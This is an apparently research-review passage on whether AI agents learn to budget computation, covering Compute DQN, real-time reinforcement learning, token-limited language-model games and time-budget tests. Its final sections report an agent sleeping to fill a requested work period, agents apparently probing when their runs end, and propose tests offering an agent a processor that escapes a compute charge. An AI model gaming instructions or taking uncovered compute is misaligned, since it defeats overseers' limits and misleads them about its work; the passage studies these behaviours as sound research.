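Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, tested whether a program can learn to respond sensibly to a charge for computation. They trained programs to play Atari games using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The standard program, DQN, uses a neural network to estimate the reward that will follow each action, and it chooses an action 12 times per second of play.

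Their modified program, Compute DQN, chooses both an action and how long to repeat it, up to eight times the usual interval, so it can decide as rarely as 1.5 times a second. Each decision subtracts a fixed charge from its reward, but repeating an action adds no charge. Orenstein and colleagues set the charge for each game by dividing the score of a fully trained DQN by the number of decisions it made. The standard program's charges would therefore add up to about as much as it earned, much like those of the agent in the running example if it kept thinking for 16.1 seconds under the charge of 3.

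Both programs made 40 million decisions in training. Compute DQN averaged 3.6 decisions a second over 46 games and scored higher than DQN on 75 percent of them. The largest gain was 487 percent and the largest loss was 30 percent.

Compute DQN also learned when a decision was worth the charge. In Pong, it decided more often just before the ball reached its paddle and less often once the ball was heading away. In Breakout, it decided more often as the ball sped up and the paddle shrank, and less often when the ball was stuck behind the wall of blocks. The researchers also varied the charge from a tenth to ten times its usual size. Higher charges led to fewer decisions and to lower scores in Breakout and Asterix, but scores in Pong barely changed.

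The claim about 75 percent of games needs some care because the two programs made equal numbers of decisions, but Compute DQN decided less often and so saw more of the game between decisions. It trained on 262 million to 1,341 million frames, depending on the game, while DQN trained on 200 million. Orenstein and colleagues reply that the games where Compute DQN saved the most computing were not the ones where its score improved most. They also acknowledge that repeating actions can help a program explore and learn, regardless of the effect on computing.

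The comparison with a DQN that always decides four times a second, close to Compute DQN's average, is a better test of choosing when to think. Compute DQN beat this fixed-rate DQN on 61 percent of 44 games. With Rainbow, a more advanced learning method, the version penalized for each decision used about a sixth of the computing and did better on 57 percent of games. The advantage in score is modest, but the saving in computing is large and consistent.

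This is good evidence that a program can learn to limit its thinking. Ordinary reward-seeking fully explains the result, because the charge lowers reward just as losing a point does. The experiment can't show what a program would do if it could use a processor that the charge didn't cover, since these programs had no such option.

### Games that keep moving

The Atari games in that experiment paused while the program computed, so the charge was the program's only reason to decide less often. Other researchers have let the game keep running while the program computes.

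One of the simplest improvements needs no extra hardware. A conventional learning program updates itself after each observation, then acts. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018) has the program act first and learn afterwards. On two robot tasks, stopping in an emergency and preventing an impact, this shortened the reaction time by roughly the length of one learning update.

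Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, gave their program exactly one time step to choose an action, during which the world carried out the previous one. They showed that the standard mathematics still applies if the description of the world includes the action under way. A leading algorithm did worse on simulated robot tasks with this delay, but a version they redesigned for it beat the original with or without the delay. Their program never decides how long to think, though, because the time step fixes that, and the program gains nothing by finishing early.

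A large neural network may need many time steps to choose an action. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, divide the resulting loss into three parts. The program loses reward while it is still learning, while it has no action ready, and because each action responds to an old observation.

Suppose a game shows 60 frames a second and a network takes a tenth of a second to choose an action. A single copy chooses 10 actions a second and leaves the other 50 frames to some default, such as doing nothing. More training cannot recover those frames. If six copies run on separate processors and start a sixtieth of a second apart, an action is ready for every frame. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the time the network takes.

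Each action still responds to a screen six frames old, and extra copies can't shorten that delay. The delay does less harm when the game is more predictable. In the worst case, the loss per action grows with 1 − p^k, where k is the number of steps the network takes to choose and p is the chance of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. This factor is zero if the game is perfectly predictable, but if p is 0.95, it is 0.26 for a delay of six steps and 0.46 for twelve.

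Riemer and colleagues tested this on simulated Game Boy and Atari consoles running at normal speed. In Tetris, a single copy of a network with a million or more parameters did no better than random play, but much larger networks remained useful when run as staggered copies. In the Atari game Krull, which is fairly predictable, staggered copies surpassed human players despite long delays. In Boxing, they struggled to stay at human level because the opponent moves erratically.

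The extra processors were valuable even though they did not speed up any single decision. An agent that expects to run a large network in a fast-moving world would have reason to want them, up to the number needed to cover every frame. But the researchers supplied one processor to each copy, and the learning program could take no action to get more.

### Language models under time pressure

Language models write their reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the time they take is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) used this relationship to build three real-time games that advance one step each time the model writes a set number of tokens. The games are Snake, a road-crossing game and a cooking game with a partner.

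One experiment compared two ways of using DeepSeek's models to play games. A planning agent reasoned without a limit. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time per step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. A reactive agent always answered within one step. Time pressure did not affect its score, but harder games lowered it from 0.89 to 0.15.

When the researchers enforced a hard budget by cutting off the planning model's reasoning at the limit, it still scored only 0.01, against 0.39 for the reactive agent. It mostly produced a useful move only when its reasoning finished within the budget. The performance profile of such a model is closer to the delivery robot's than to the running example's, because reasoning stopped halfway may be useless.

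Wen and colleagues did better with two models running at once. One plans without interruption while the other reads the unfinished plan and makes a move before each step ends. Together they scored 0.58 at the highest time pressure. They also beat both simpler agents in all three games in a check with a real clock, where the games advanced every six minutes. The pair uses more computing than either of those agents, which may account for part of its advantage. The researchers also had to choose how to split the time between the two models, and the best setting varied from about 2,000 tokens for Snake and the cooking game to 5,000 for the road game.

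Schneider and colleagues instead trained one small model to decide when to stop reasoning. It trained on games that kept running while it reasoned, and it saw each new state before it had finished. The games began with a step every 1,600 tokens and sped up on a fixed schedule. The researchers compared this model with one trained under a fixed cap on reasoning for each move and one trained on games that waited. They tested all three on a version of Frogger that none had trained on, with a step every 50 tokens.

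| Training | Lost by acting too late | Lost by a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games that waited | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed cap on reasoning | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Learned when to stop | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The capped model always moved in time but often moved badly. The model that learned when to stop risked being late but made far fewer mistakes, which is the trade-off the stopping rule describes. This advantage disappeared when the game allowed 400 tokens a step, with the capped model winning 97.2 percent of its games and the other model 94.6 percent. Choosing when to stop therefore helped only when time was short.

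I think this is the clearest evidence that a language model can learn to stop thinking at a sensible point. But it comes from a single small model playing simple games, with tokens as a proxy for seconds. The training rewarded winning, so the model may have learned good habits for each situation without estimating the value of another token.

### Whether language models know their own budgets

An agent can follow the stopping rule only if it has some idea of how long its thinking takes, which ordinary training doesn't teach. *Engagement Process* (2026) reports results for models trained with rewards only for correct answers. Asked to answer within 1,000 tokens, one such model was right 78.6 percent of the time, but only 28.4 percent of its answers were both right and within the limit. Another, allowed up to 16,000 tokens in training, got equally many right but met the limit with only 3.7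 percent.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether models can forecast what a task will use. They let five leading models work without a limit on four kinds of task, including box-pushing puzzles and software repairs. They then replayed each run and asked the same model at every step how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or say the task was impossible.

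Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated on every kind of task. On runs that eventually failed, the models still estimated the chance of success at above 70 percent after using 60 percent of the budget. Ability at the task correlated only weakly with ability at forecasting, at about 0.35.

Even these poor forecasts were useful. Stopping whenever the model predicted that a task was impossible saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether a task was feasible from 25.5 to about 90 percent, but the ranges it predicted for the remaining tokens contained the true figure less than half the time.

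Token counts do not reliably measure elapsed time once a model uses tools. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that the total time then includes waiting for each tool to respond, so a model that writes little can still take a long time.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents 222 tasks from 18 existing tests and told them to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could look at a clock. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 percent of the requested time in 63 percent of its runs, compared with 39 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times longer and Fable only 1.9 times longer. Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, except on open-ended work that it could keep improving.

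The researchers had asked Astra to keep working, so its long runs don't show that it wanted more computing time. In 14 of the 158 runs they reviewed, Astra went to sleep after it appeared to have finished, which filled the requested time without using it to think. Fable's early finishes are equally hard to interpret, since stopping when the work is done may be sensible or may be a failure to follow the instruction.

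The agents in this test mostly overestimated how long a task would take, whereas the models Lin and colleagues studied underestimated the tokens still to come. The two tests differ in too many ways to explain why the errors went in opposite directions. Either error can lead an agent to a bad choice. The faster delivery robot has two minutes to finish a 90-second bridge plan. If it overestimates the planning time by more than a third, it takes the detour and loses 13.5 units. If the slower robot underestimates by more than a third, it starts a plan it can't finish in time and wastes the three minutes it spends planning.

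When the researchers removed information about time from the record of a finished run, Sol's typical error in estimating how long the run had lasted grew fivefold, and Astra's grew two and a half times. These agents seem to judge time mainly from clocks and timestamps, so a designer who wants them to respect a time budget should make sure they can see a clock.

### Looking for agents that seek compute

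None of these programs and models could get more hardware, so their results provide little evidence about whether an agent would try to. Reports from outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation which found that agents, believed to come from internal runs at OpenAI, had tried to find out when their runs would end.

An agent that valued its running time might behave this way. In the running example, a warning just before an interruption was worth up to 25 units per decision. But training may also have rewarded agents for finishing tasks, and knowing the time left helps with that whatever the agent thinks about its own computing. Or the agent may be copying what people do when they work to a deadline. A single episode isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and neither is a single case of an agent taking an extra processor.

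An experiment could distinguish them by changing what computing is worth to the agent while keeping everything else the same. Suppose an agent faces decisions like those in the running example and can give up some of its score to double its speed. If it reasons about the value of computing, it should give up as much as 19.2 units a decision at speed 1 but only 5.0 at speed 8. It should give up nothing if a free expert answer is about to arrive or if it has no decisions left. An agent that has learned only that more time and hardware tend to go with higher rewards would probably give up about the same amount in all these cases.

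Researchers could study a charge the same way, by offering the agent a processor that the charge does not cover, inside a test environment where taking it harms nobody. As the charge rises from zero to 3 units per billion operations, the most that a calculating agent would give up for this processor should rise from 19.2 to 32.5 units. An agent that accepts the purpose of the charge would leave the processor alone at either charge.
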